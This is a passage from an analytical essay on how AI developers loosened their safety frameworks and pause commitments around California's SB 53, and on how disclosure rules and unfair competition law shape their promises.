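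The most suggestive evidence of this came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause. That month, OpenAI also narrowed a duty under its own framework in a clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to KQED, an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

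Developers began loosening their frameworks in spring 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so the timing does not prove that the law was responsible. OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors in April, and Anthropic narrowed its security requirement in May. Anthropic also blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation for its rewrite, so by its own account it wanted more regulation. Competition probably explains more of the change than SB 53 does, though Anthropic would have had little reason to mention legal risk if that had played a part.

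There is also some evidence that laws add substance. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework with regulators in mind, and it includes a section on incidents. That section did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct. Laws explain less of the spread of frameworks, because Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

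OpenAI published its separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic likewise covers its legal requirements outside its main policy. This may simply be a convenient way to deal with several laws, but it could also let a developer make modest commitments to regulators in one document and ambitious promises in another that it regards as voluntary. California's use of unfair competition law limits this strategy, since the state can treat any misleading assurance to the public as a violation.

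That approach has a drawback too, because it may lead other developers to disclose less. NPR notes that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A protection like the one for pilots who report hazards could cover AI developers' prompt incident reports without excusing the conduct that caused the incidents. It would be most useful for the many failures that harm nobody and that SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report.

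Making a promise vaguer can be an improvement. If Alyeska had faced penalties for false claims, it might have dropped its forecast that crews would recover 65 percent of a large spill, and regulators would have been better informed without it. A developer that stops claiming it can keep risks acceptably low may likewise be withdrawing a promise it couldn't keep. The loss is greater when it drops a commitment it could have met, such as a commitment to pause. SB 53 at least gives outsiders a record to help them tell these cases apart, because a developer must publish its reasons whenever it makes a material change to its framework.
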